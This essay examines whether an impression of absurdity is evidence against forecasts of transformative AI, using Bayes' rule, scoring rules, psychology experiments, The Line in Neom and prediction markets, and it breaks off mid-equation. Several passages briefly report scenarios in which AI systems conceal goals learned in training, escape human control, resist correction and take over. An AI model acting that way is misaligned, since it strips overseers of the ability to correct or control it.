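# Absurdity as evidence in forecasts about transformative AI

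## What it means to call a forecast absurd

Some forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe machines that nobody can switch off, a world economy that doubles in under three years, or systems that outdo every scientist while daily life goes on much as before. Many people who hear such forecasts call them absurd. They are expressing disbelief, but also arguing that a claim so different from how things usually go is probably false. Philosophers, forecasters and people who work on AI disagree about how good this argument is.

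Government planners now face the same problem. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five possible versions of 2030. In Slow Burn, technical progress slows after 2028 and AI adds little to economic growth. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, conceal goals they picked up in training, and hold significant control over critical systems. *AI Scenarios 2030* does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so readers deciding how seriously to treat Take-Off have to supply their own probability, and at first they may have little to go on except how the scenario sounds.

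### Four broad forecasts

In some forecasts, AI systems escape human control, pursue their own aims and resist correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Such forecasts contradict the belief that a machine is a tool that does what its owner wants and can be unplugged if it doesn't.

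Other forecasters expect explosive growth, which economists who study the question define as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes the objection that the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and people plan their savings and careers assuming this will continue.

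In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, very important but still "normal". In slides with the same title, Narayanan expected the transformative effects to unfold over decades and summed up the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." In his later *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he keeps this framework unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Government Office for Science also allows that high capability could coexist with low adoption, because of law, culture, cost or the habits of organisations. This forecast sounds less moderate when one pictures it, because it contradicts the belief that if machines could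 do the work of the best human minds, the rest of life would change quickly too.

Finally, AI progress may stall. The official summary of the *International AI safety report 2026* lists a slowdown or plateau among the possibilities through 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes a narrower doubt that people who expect slower progress tend to raise. They say AI could take over AI research and still hit a bottleneck before it matches top experts at everything else, for instance because data from other fields is hard to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not argue for it. A stall contradicts the belief that a strong trend will continue. That belief is hard to give up after eighteen months in which nearly all forecasters expected too little progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated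 it*.

These four can overlap. Take-Off combines AI systems that resist control with substantial economic growth, and a stall could follow several years of rapid change. So a person's probabilities for the four need not add up to 100%, unless that person defines the four so that only one can happen.

### Transformative AI and timelines

Many of these disputes concern transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He mainly means systems that could automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. The definition does not specify whether that future would be good.

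A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI arrives. Karnofsky, writing in 2021, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, leaving about a third for later dates or never. People often hear a timeline as a single year, which makes the forecast sound stranger than it is. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the arrival of superhuman AI in a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. They later added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived) were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year if the probability rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over decades, because most of it then lies after the peak.

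Forecasters also change their timelines. In November 2026, some of the same people gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Anyone at the bottom of that range still thinks such a system probably won't arrive before 2028.

Forecasts also differ in which event they date. Mowshowitz lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer make a difference, and the death of everyone. Two forecasters who both say "2028" may therefore mean different events and disagree widely about what will happen by then.

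### The impression and the verdict

The word "absurd" is itself ambiguous. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that crying "Absurd!" had predicted the last few centuries so poorly that people would have done better to say "I don't know". Some readers objected in the comments, and one of them later suggested that the discussion had confused two meanings of the word.

Calling a forecast absurd can mean that it seems implausible on the surface because it does not resemble what usually happens. This impression comes in degrees and can serve as evidence. "Absurd!" can also be a verdict that the forecast is extremely unlikely to come true. The commenter wrote that someone who calls a claim unlikely might mean that its chance is below 15%, whereas someone who cries "Absurd!" means below one in a hundred, or one in a thousand. The commenter thought that surface implausibility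 was some evidence against a claim about the distant future but could never by itself justify that verdict.

It is easy to confuse the impression that a forecast is absurd with the verdict that it is impossible. According to *absurdity heuristic*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's post, the heuristic "classifies highly untypical situations as 'absurd', or impossible". "Untypical" describes the impression and "impossible" the verdict, and nothing in the phrase connects them. A little probability theory shows how much it would take to infer the verdict from the impression.

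### A founder, an investor and Bayes' rule

One of Karnofsky's examples of a claim that sounds too wild to believe is a founder's announcement, "My startup is going to be the next Google." Suppose she instead claims only that her company will be worth a billion dollars within ten years, which is easier to check, and an investor has to decide how far to believe her. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

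The investor's credence is the probability he assigns to the claim, and his prior is his credence before he counts a given piece of evidence. He can get a prior from a base rate, which is how often claims of this kind turn out true. To find the base rate, he has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. The prior can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose one in 100,000 new companies reaches a billion dollars, but one in 100 of those that professional investors have already funded does. The founder has such funding, so the investor uses the narrower class and starts at 1%.

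Next he learns that her sales have tripled in each of the last three years. The force of this evidence lies in its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If 55% of the companies that go on to succeed show such growth, and 5% of those that do not, the ratio is 11. Bayes' rule gives the change in credence that follows. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

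posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E, the same rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H))

A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 11 gives 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, and the investor's credence rises to 10%.

Then the founder explains what her company makes, and it sounds ridiculous. That impression is also evidence, and the investor can treat it the same way. Suppose that, among funded companies with sales like hers, 90% of the eventual failures and 60% of the eventual successes sound ridiculous at this stage. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two thirds. The odds of success fall from 1:9 to 2:27, so his credence drops only modestly, from 10% to about 7%.

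To be justified in saying "absurd" and meaning one chance in a thousand, he would have to move his odds from 1:9 to 1:999, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1/111. Even if every company that failed had sounded ridiculous, fewer than one in a hundred of those that succeeded could have. He cannot infer that ratio from the strength of his reaction. He would need a record of which companies sounded ridiculous and which succeeded. If he set his credence at exactly zero, no sales figures could ever change his mind, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

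### Scoring the investor

After some years, the investor can check whether he was well calibrated: about one in ten of the companies he gave a 10% chance should have succeeded, about one in a hundred of those he gave a 1% chance, and so on. Calibration is a modest standard, because he could meet it by giving every funded company a 1% chance, even if he couldn't tell a promising company from a hopeless one.

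The log score is more demanding. For each forecast it is the logarithm of the probability that the investor gave to what in fact happened. Certainty in the right outcome scores 0, everything else scores below 0, and confident errors cost most. Suppose he hears ten pitches, all of them ridiculous, and gives every company the same chance of success. One of the ten succeeds. His total, in natural logarithms, depends on the chance he gave:

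| Chance of success given to each company | Total log score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −6.93 |
| 10% | −3.25 |
| 1% | −4.70 |
| 0.1% | −6.92 |
| 0.01% | −9.21 |

A forecast of 10% scores best, which matches how often such companies succeeded. An investor who said 0.1% was on the right side nine times out of ten but scored barely better than someone who said 50% to everything. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post had made nearly the same calculation. A forecaster who says 1% when 10% would have been right loses a factor of ten on each claim that comes true, far more than the small gains on the other nine claims can offset.

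The table also shows that Yudkowsky's remark needs qualifying. The investor who said 1% was overconfident but still did clearly better than "I don't know". Whether crying "Absurd!" is worse than admitting ignorance depends on the probability the forecaster assigns and on how often absurd-sounding things of that kind happen. If all ten companies had failed, the most dismissive investor would have scored best.

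### When every candidate sounds absurd

When the investor lowers his probability for the founder's claim, he can raise it for a believable alternative, which is that her company, like most, never reaches a billion dollars. A forecaster of AI may not have an alternative that is as easy to believe.

Sceptics about AI often start from the principle that "Crazy things rarely happen", as Williams (2026) does in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He applies it to forecasts of the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. He doesn't dismiss these forecasts as absurd, and writes that sceptics must allow that the people they doubt might be right. But a low prior for one forecast means a high prior for its alternatives taken together, and here the alternatives are also odd. If we assign less probability to a loss of control, we must assign more to explosive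 growth, to brilliant machines in a barely altered society, to a sudden halt in a technology that has been advancing faster than forecasters expected, or to some mixture or further possibility that may sound just as odd. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the term "crazyism" for the view that something crazy must be among the core truths about a topic.

If every forecast about AI sounds absurd, a forecaster cannot avoid absurdity by choosing the one that sounds sane. How much evidence, then, does an impression of absurdity provide against any one forecast?

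## How people judge claims absurd, and when the judgement fails

### Resemblance and probability

People usually judge a forecast absurd on impression, often before they have thought about it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky proposed that this impression is the opposite of a well-known mental shortcut called representativeness. The less an outcome resembles what we expect a process to produce, the less probable we think it is. His examples of events that seem unlikely for this reason included eggs unscrambling themselves, water flowing uphill and machines thinking.

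Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can badly misjudge probability when they rely on resemblance. Yudkowsky (2006) recounts their experiments in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. In the most famous one, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and ranked statements about her by probability. Of these students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and in general P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two claims A and B.

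In a second experiment, played for real money, Tversky and Kahneman told 125 students that a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R) would be rolled 20 times. The students won $25 if the sequence they had picked appeared somewhere in the rolls. About 65% picked GRGRRR over RGRRR, although any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter. The longer one has a larger share of green, so it looks more like the die. The students felt that it was more likely without deciding to judge probability by resemblance. If absurdity works the same way, a person who finds a forecast absurd can't inspect the steps that led to the impression.

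Yudkowsky offered the mirror image as a conjecture he hadn't tested, and allowed that the brain might detect absurdity separately. He also suspected that people react more strongly when an absurdity would ruin a plan or suggests cheating. "I saw a little blue man yesterday" is odd, but "give me your wallet and a little blue man will bring you gold" makes people angry. He thought this might be why people object so violently to projections of future technology. If so, part of their reaction is suspicion of the person making the forecast, which is weak evidence about how often such forecasts come true.

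Resemblance can also make a forecast seem more likely than it is. At a congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher probabilities to the same suspension combined with a Russian invasion of Poland. Fitting details can make a story about AI more believable in the same way, even though each one lowers the chance that the whole story will come true.

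### Judging by precedent

Much of the experimental work on what people consider possible has been done with children. In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children whether various events could happen in real life. Children aged four to six mostly said that nobody could keep a pet zebra, grow a beard down to their toes or drink onion juice. Eight-year-olds accepted more of these events, but far fewer than adults did. The children had understood the question, since they agreed that a person could eat an apple and denied that anyone could walk through a brick wall. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this experiment and the many that followed it.

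Other research groups have since found the same pattern, including in China and Iran. Rarity alone doesn't produce it, since children who see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one generally understand that a blind draw could produce the red one. Children also treat improbable and impossible events differently in some respects. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, Stahl and Feigenson (2024) report experiments comparing what 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after each kind of event. Older children may also accept more of the improbable events as possible when they can answer "unlikely" as well as "impossible", so some of the denials may come from having to answer yes or no when their impression is a matter of degree.

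Precedents change children's minds more reliably than explanations do. Goulding and colleagues describe an experiment in which children heard how a juicer works. An explanation that used apple juice as its example did not persuade them that a person could drink cauliflower juice, but more of them accepted this when the example was pickle juice. Children who had heard of someone with a pet elephant were also more willing to believe that someone could have a pet zebra.

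Adults accept that someone could keep a zebra as a pet, but they may also judge what is possible by looking for something similar that has already happened. Goulding and Friedman (2021) tested this idea in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*. They recruited 303 American adults and kept the 120 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Of these, 56 rated whether each of 80 events could ever happen, on a scale from 1 to 5. The other 64 rated whether they had heard of each event, or one like it, happening. The events ranged from ordinary to impossible, and included 14 that the researchers had chosen as plausible only in the future.

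Across the 80 events, average ratings of possibility and of similarity to known events had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because almost any theory predicts that people will know of nothing similar to an impossible event. For the 18 events that people found neither clearly impossible nor clearly familiar, the correlation was 0.61, so similarity accounted for about 37% of the variation in judged possibility. The researchers called the result preliminary. They compared averages over many people and did not show that hearing of a precedent changes an adult's mind.

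Still, this study bears more directly on technology forecasts than the work with children does. Adults often have to judge whether something could happen without knowing what would cause or prevent it. In an example from Goulding and colleagues, people usually agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, although few could name a biological limit between the two. They know of people who lived a little past 100, but 200 is too far from any case they have heard of. An economy that doubles in under three years is similarly far from any that people have known.

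Adults also tend to mix up what can happen with what ought to. Under time pressure, they become more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but they don't make the same mistake about merely improbable events. In another study, adults who considered more extraordinary actions permissible also considered more extraordinary achievements possible. Someone who finds machines in control repugnant might therefore underrate how likely that is, but the questions were about teleportation and whether an owner may eat her dead dog, so this is a long extrapolation.

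### Remembering and imagining

Tversky and Kahneman also studied availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" is easier to recall than "park", though the reverse is true. The same habit affects judgements of danger. Psychologists found that people's errors about common causes of death correlated strongly with what two newspapers had reported, at 0.85 and 0.89.

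People seem to have particular trouble judging dangers larger than any they remember. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst possible, and many refused heavily subsidised insurance. He infers that people may also underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody has experienced it. The flood research studied adults facing real hazards, but applying it to extinction is his own extrapolation. Availability, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, could also make people overestimate the danger from AI, since films and novels have given many of them vivid examples of machines turning on their makers.

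To test whether picturing an event changes children's belief that it could happen, Lane and colleagues (2016) asked six- to eight-year-olds to imagine impossible events, such as turning applesauce back into an apple, and improbable ones, such as turning applesauce blue. The children were better at imagining the improbable events, but often still denied that these could happen. In another experiment, children of six and seven explained how someone might come to own a peacock (from a pet shop, for instance) and then overwhelmingly denied that anyone could have one. So a child can describe a route to an outcome without believing that the outcome is possible. Adults start with far more knowledge of how things come about, so they may or may not resist forecasts about AI in the same way.

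### Growth that compounds

The evidence on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period, comes from adults. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) give the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. They expected many readers to find this hard to believe, and much harder than the prediction that the same series, run backwards, would fall to 3.

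Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria had measured the error in 1975. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarise their model in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Suppose that a quantity grows in each period by a factor of e^b, where e is about 2.718 and b sets the speed. People continue the series as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. In the example above, b is 1, so the index really multiplies by about 2.7 each year. Someone with α at 1 and β at 0.2 would multiply it by only 1.22. Starting from 148 in 1975, that person would predict about 400 for 1980, which is too low by a factor of 55.

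More recent work suggests that people have trouble with exponential curves rather than with extrapolation in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and they were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

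Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe a pervasive tendency to treat exponential growth as linear, and link it to costly decisions outside the laboratory. They found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. This is an association, so some unmeasured trait might still explain part of it.

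Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would make the world economy about 190 times larger in twenty years. Someone who adds 30% of the original amount each year would expect it to be only seven times larger. A person may therefore accept the growth rate but call the outcome it implies absurd. But the experiments concern how people extend a trend, and they are not evidence about whether a trend in AI or the economy will continue. Someone who doubts that growth could stay at 30% for twenty years is not making this mistake.

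### When the heuristic becomes a bias

Unfamiliar things are usually less likely, so people who use the absurdity heuristic are often right. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* describes three circumstances in which using it is an error.

One case where the judgement fails is when we know the underlying laws. Almost everything we let go of falls, so a rising object seems absurd. But an object rises if it weighs less than the air it displaces. At room temperature, a litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium less than 0.2. A balloon made of three grams of rubber and filled with ten litres of helium weighs under 5 grams and displaces about 12 grams of air, so it rises. The law that explains why most things fall also predicts this exception. Yudkowsky concluded that such a calculation should completely override the impression of absurdity, though people may not trust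 it until they see the balloon rise.

People can also have good evidence against a surface rule without knowing a law that explains it. Yudkowsky's example is studies finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. Many people reject the finding because they know that medicine cures. They may also have other reasons, and he reserved the term "absurdity bias" for cases in which the sense of absurdity stops them from taking in the evidence.

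One commenter on his post suggested that such people distrust abstract reasoning because it seems to them more prone to error than a direct impression. They have a point, since an argument that needs seven independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 48% chance of holding. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people overestimate the chance that several events will all occur. The calculation for the balloon takes two or three steps, and anyone can check them. A forecast about AI may rest on many contested steps, in which case the evidence should weaken the impression of absurdity but not override it.

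The heuristic also fails when the process is not stable over the forecast period. People judge absurdity by how things have looked so far, so their impression is informative only if things will go on looking much the same. Yudkowsky thought that the surface rules of human life do not last for fifty years, so the future usually seems absurd to the people who come before it. This removes a reason to disbelieve a strange forecast but gives no reason to believe it. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of the impression moves towards 1, so the forecaster's credence depends on the other evidence.

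Some rules are more durable. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nothing that happened in the 20th century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists had established by 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists understood it in 1850, and that it survives because Einstein counted mass as a form of energy. Another asked which aspects of the world stay stable, and for how long, and thought researchers knew too little about this to support such a strong statement. Without an answer, a forecaster can't easily tell whether a rule such as "the economy grows by a few percent a year" is closer to the conservation of energy or to a temporary trend.

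### Alexander's regress

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made fun of Neom, a development in the Saudi desert whose centrepiece, The Line, was to be a city inside a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, in his comparison, as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether he was relying on the absurdity heuristic, given that he took seriously ideas that many people find absurd, such as the risk from AI. He replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022) that every argument eventually rests on something the arguer accepts because denying it seems absurd.

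Suppose he had calculated that The Line would cost ten times its budget. He would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could support this by studying the cost of other Saudi projects, but then he would be assuming that Saudi Arabia has no secret, superior construction technology. He could look for evidence against that too, but he would need yet another assumption. To finish, he would have to accept some assumptions without checking them, though refusing to check any would be closed-minded.

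He thought that an argument written for others can stop at the first assumption its readers accept. Almost nobody defended Neom, so he could point to its absurdity without arguing further. When he was young, he had read a group of sceptics who responded to a book of studies on extrasensory perception by laughing at it. He thought ridicule was not enough in that case, because people disagreed about the question and the sceptics had given the undecided no arguments.

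Alexander accepted Yudkowsky's three cases but thought that they help only when someone else supplies the contrary facts "on a silver platter". For people thinking alone, he offered what he called parts of a mediocre answer. They can record predictions and check their calibration, to learn whether they dismiss things too soon. They can also reconsider when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally check a belief they feel certain about, in case it is false.

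Alexander's last suggestion was to ask why a claim has come up. If someone picks a number between one and a million for no reason, we can dismiss the idea that it will win a draw. But the Saudi government said that it could build The Line, so anyone who dismisses the plan has to explain why a government would waste $500 billion on it. Alexander's explanation was that the king was a megalomaniac and his subjects were afraid to object. He said that he hated Bulverism, which means explaining why people believe something instead of showing that it is false, and admitted that his explanation came close to it.

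The regress shows that every argument rests on unargued premises, but some premises are better stopping points than others. "A skyscraper as long as Ireland is absurd" rests on a first impression, whereas "The Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else" is a claim about construction costs, which can be checked against many past cases. If Alexander had gone down one level to the second claim, he would still have been assuming something, but he would have been relying on a base rate instead of an impression.

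### What happened to The Line

Events so far have supported Alexander's mockery of The Line. When the project was introduced, officials expected it to have between one million and 1.5 million residents by 2030. By 2024 they expected fewer than 300,000, and a source told Bloomberg that only 2.4 of its 170 kilometres would be complete by 2030, according to Dezeen's *Saudi Arabia lowers predicted number of residents at The Line by 2030*. Dezeen also reported that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund later asked consultants to review whether the project was feasible, and that Neom cancelled a contract for a 12.5-kilometre tunnel under the city. In May 2026, *The Line?* in the design magazine Domus put the reported target at about 100,000 residents.

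Work on The Line then stopped. In June 2026 the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, in *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (2026), reported a halt of at least four years, and in October the engineering journalist Hochwarth (2026), in *The Line wird immer kleiner*, wrote that the project was at a standstill. That month, sources told Reuters that Saudi Arabia would scrap a $2.5 billion stadium planned inside The Line for the 2034 football World Cup, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026).

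The heuristic was right here, at least about 2030, but conditions were favourable. No physical law or body of evidence outweighed the impression that the plan was absurd. Planners and architects who did the detailed work had reached much the same conclusion, and had questioned the plan's costs and feasibility since 2021. The cost and speed of large construction projects also change slowly enough for past experience to be a fair guide over ten years, whereas AI has been changing much faster.

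One failed project is also weak evidence of how confident the mockers should have been. Suppose one person gave The Line a 10% chance of opening on schedule and another gave it 1%. If it misses its date, the first will have given that outcome a 90% probability and the second 99%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of the more dismissive forecaster. To tell which of them was better calibrated, we would need their forecasts for many absurd-sounding plans, including any that succeeded.

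## How far an impression of absurdity should move a probability

### A detector for false claims

How far to trust a sense of absurdity as a sign that a claim is false depends on two rates. The hit rate is the share of false claims that seem absurd, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that do. Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate gives the likelihood ratio that a forecaster needs for Bayes' rule.

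Both rates depend on the kind of claim. The following figures are invented. In everyday matters, suppose that 95% of false claims sound absurd and only 5% of true ones do, so the likelihood ratio is 5/95, or 1/19. For events fifty years off, suppose that 90% of false claims sound absurd, but so do 60% of true ones, because even a correct description of a distant future contains a good deal that looks wrong today. The ratio is then 60/90, or two thirds. Now take 1,000 claims of each kind, of which 200 are true, so that the prior is 20%:

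| | Everyday claims | Claims about fifty years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that sound absurd | 10 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| False claims that sound absurd | 760 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Chance that an absurd-sounding claim is true | 10/770 = 1.3% | 120/840 = 14% |
| Chance that an ordinary-sounding claim is true | 190/230 = 83% | 80/160 = 50% |

An everyday claim that sounds absurd drops from 20% to about 1.3%, and most people can reasonably stop thinking about it. The long-range claim drops only to about 14%. The impression of absurdity catches nearly as many false long-range claims as false everyday ones, but most true long-range claims also sound absurd. The listener can't feel this difference, because the impression may be equally strong for both kinds of claim.

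A forecaster can also mistakenly count the impression twice. If the 20% came from a record of absurd-sounding forecasts, it already includes whatever evidence the impression provides, so the forecaster should not lower it again.

### Is "Absurd!" worse than a coin toss?

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky wrote that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic had done "worse than maximum entropy". A maximum-entropy forecast is the most uncertain one possible. It spreads probability evenly over all the possible outcomes, which means 50% each way on a yes-or-no question. One could check his remark with the log score.

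Suppose a forecaster gives probability q to every claim she dismisses, and a fraction f of those claims come true. Her average log score per claim is

f × ln q + (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

Someone who says 50% every time scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. Setting the two equal and solving for f gives the break-even point:

f = ln(2(1 − q)) / ln((1 − q)/q)

If "absurd" means 1%, then f is ln 1.98 divided by ln 99, or 14.9%. Each time a dismissed claim fails, the forecaster who said 1% gains 0.683 over the one who said 50%. Each time one comes true, she loses 3.912, which wipes out the gains from nearly six correct dismissals. So she does worse than a coin toss only if more than about 15% of the claims she dismisses come true. More extreme dismissals have lower break-even points:

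| Probability given to each dismissed claim | Share that must come true before 50% scores better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26.8% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% |
| One in a million | 5.0% |

Yudkowsky also wrote that the heuristic had "ruled out" what actually happened. If that means a probability of zero, a single surprise proves him right, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it means 1%, he needed to show that more than 15% of dismissed claims came true, but he gave no count.

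His comparison also depends on how one frames the question. If someone lists 100 incompatible descriptions of life in 2075, one of which must be correct, the maximum-entropy forecast gives each of them 1%, so "I don't know" and "absurd, about 1%" are the same forecast. A coin toss is a fair benchmark for a single yes-or-no question, but a forecaster can't coherently give 50% to each of the 100 descriptions.

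One commenter doubted that the heuristic had done so badly. The commenter agreed that it had failed every time among things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, but called these "a highly self-selected sample". Across all predictions made in 1900, the commenter thought it had probably done a fair bit better than maximum entropy, and remembered a list from that year of which perhaps half had come true or nearly so. That recollection was about published predictions in general, so we can't infer from it how many of the ridiculed ones came true.

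Yudkowsky's own example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in a company on the "absurd" promise that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. People retell this story because the technology worked. If 20 of 1,000 ridiculed claims come true, and people remember all 20 but only five of the failures, then 80% of the cases they remember are successes. The true rate is 2%, far below the break-even point. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

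### Right 99.9% of the time

Selective memory can make dismissal look worse than it is, but judging it by how often the dismissers were right makes it look better than it is. Scott Alexander describes several people who rely on "heuristics that almost always work." A security guard ignores every noise because it is almost always the wind. A doctor tells every patient to take two aspirin and wait. A futurist denies that any new invention will change everything, and has a better record than rivals who sometimes believe hype. All of them are right about 99.9% of the time, but Alexander argues that a rock with the same answer carved on it would do their jobs equally well.

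In another of his examples, a volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava, while others secretly consult a rock inscribed with "The volcano is not erupting". The honest advisers raise false alarms and lose influence, until nobody is left who would notice a real eruption.

Some invented numbers illustrate why accuracy misleads the queen. Suppose an honest adviser, over 1,000 years, warns in the one year with an eruption and in 100 of the quiet years. She is right in 90% of years, against 99.9% for the rock. Yet after one of her warnings the chance of an eruption is 1 in 101, about ten times the usual rate. If she states that probability when she warns and almost zero otherwise, her total log score is about −5.6. Someone who says 0.1% every year scores −7.9, and someone who trusts the rock completely scores minus infinity. A 1% chance justifies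 evacuating if the evacuation would do less than a hundredth of the harm the eruption would. If a missed event would do little harm, the rock may be good enough.

Alexander also worried that such heuristics make people too confident in experts who agree. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may rise to 99.999% after several experts concur, even though the experts only applied the same heuristic. A forecaster can make the same mistake with impressions of absurdity. If ten colleagues all find a fifty-year forecast absurd, and the forecaster treats their reactions as independent, the combined likelihood ratio is (2/3)^10, or about 1/58, and a 20% prior falls to 0.4%. But the colleagues have similar backgrounds and share a sense of what is normal, so their ten reactions may provide little more evidence than one, which would lower the probability only to about 14%.

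### Long shots on Polymarket and Kalshi

Prediction markets provide a large record of how often unlikely events happen. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event occurs, so a price of 20 cents can stand for a 20% chance. In 2025 Polymarket reported that, a month before the outcome, its prices had been on the correct side of 50 cents 90.4% of the time. But *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended in No, so always predicting No would have been right for about three quarters of them.

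Fan and his co-authors therefore looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, such as military strikes. One day before the first public report, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of them. Prices were right for all 51 central-bank rate decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance.

A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, the prediction-market contract for a strike by that date traded at 20 cents, while the contract for a strike by December 31 traded at 75. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that soon. Across 282 sets of contracts on the same question with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. Someone who calls "superhuman AI by 2028" absurd may likewise be objecting to the date, in which case their reaction is weak evidence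 about whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2060.

People who bet on outsiders at the racetrack have long paid too much for them, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found the same bias in more than 300,000 contract prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Prices were informative overall, but buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. At such low prices, small errors in probability produce large percentage losses. A 5-cent contract that pays off 3% of the time loses its buyers 40%, although its price overstates the probability by only two percentage points. There was some evidence that the bias was shrinking.

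The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades and found that the result depends on how one averages:

| How purchases under 10 cents count | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| By money spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
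| Each event equally, with its related contracts pooled | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Long shots tended to be worse bets in events with many contracts, such as an election with a long list of candidates, and in the events that attracted the most money. In politics, long shots lost 46% of the money spent on them, but in sports they showed no clear loss. But the average errors in probability were tiny. By all three methods, long shots won at a rate within about a quarter of a percentage point of the rate their prices implied.

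Long shots also seem more overpriced when the outcome is further off. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes by fitting the equation

ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(odds implied by the price)

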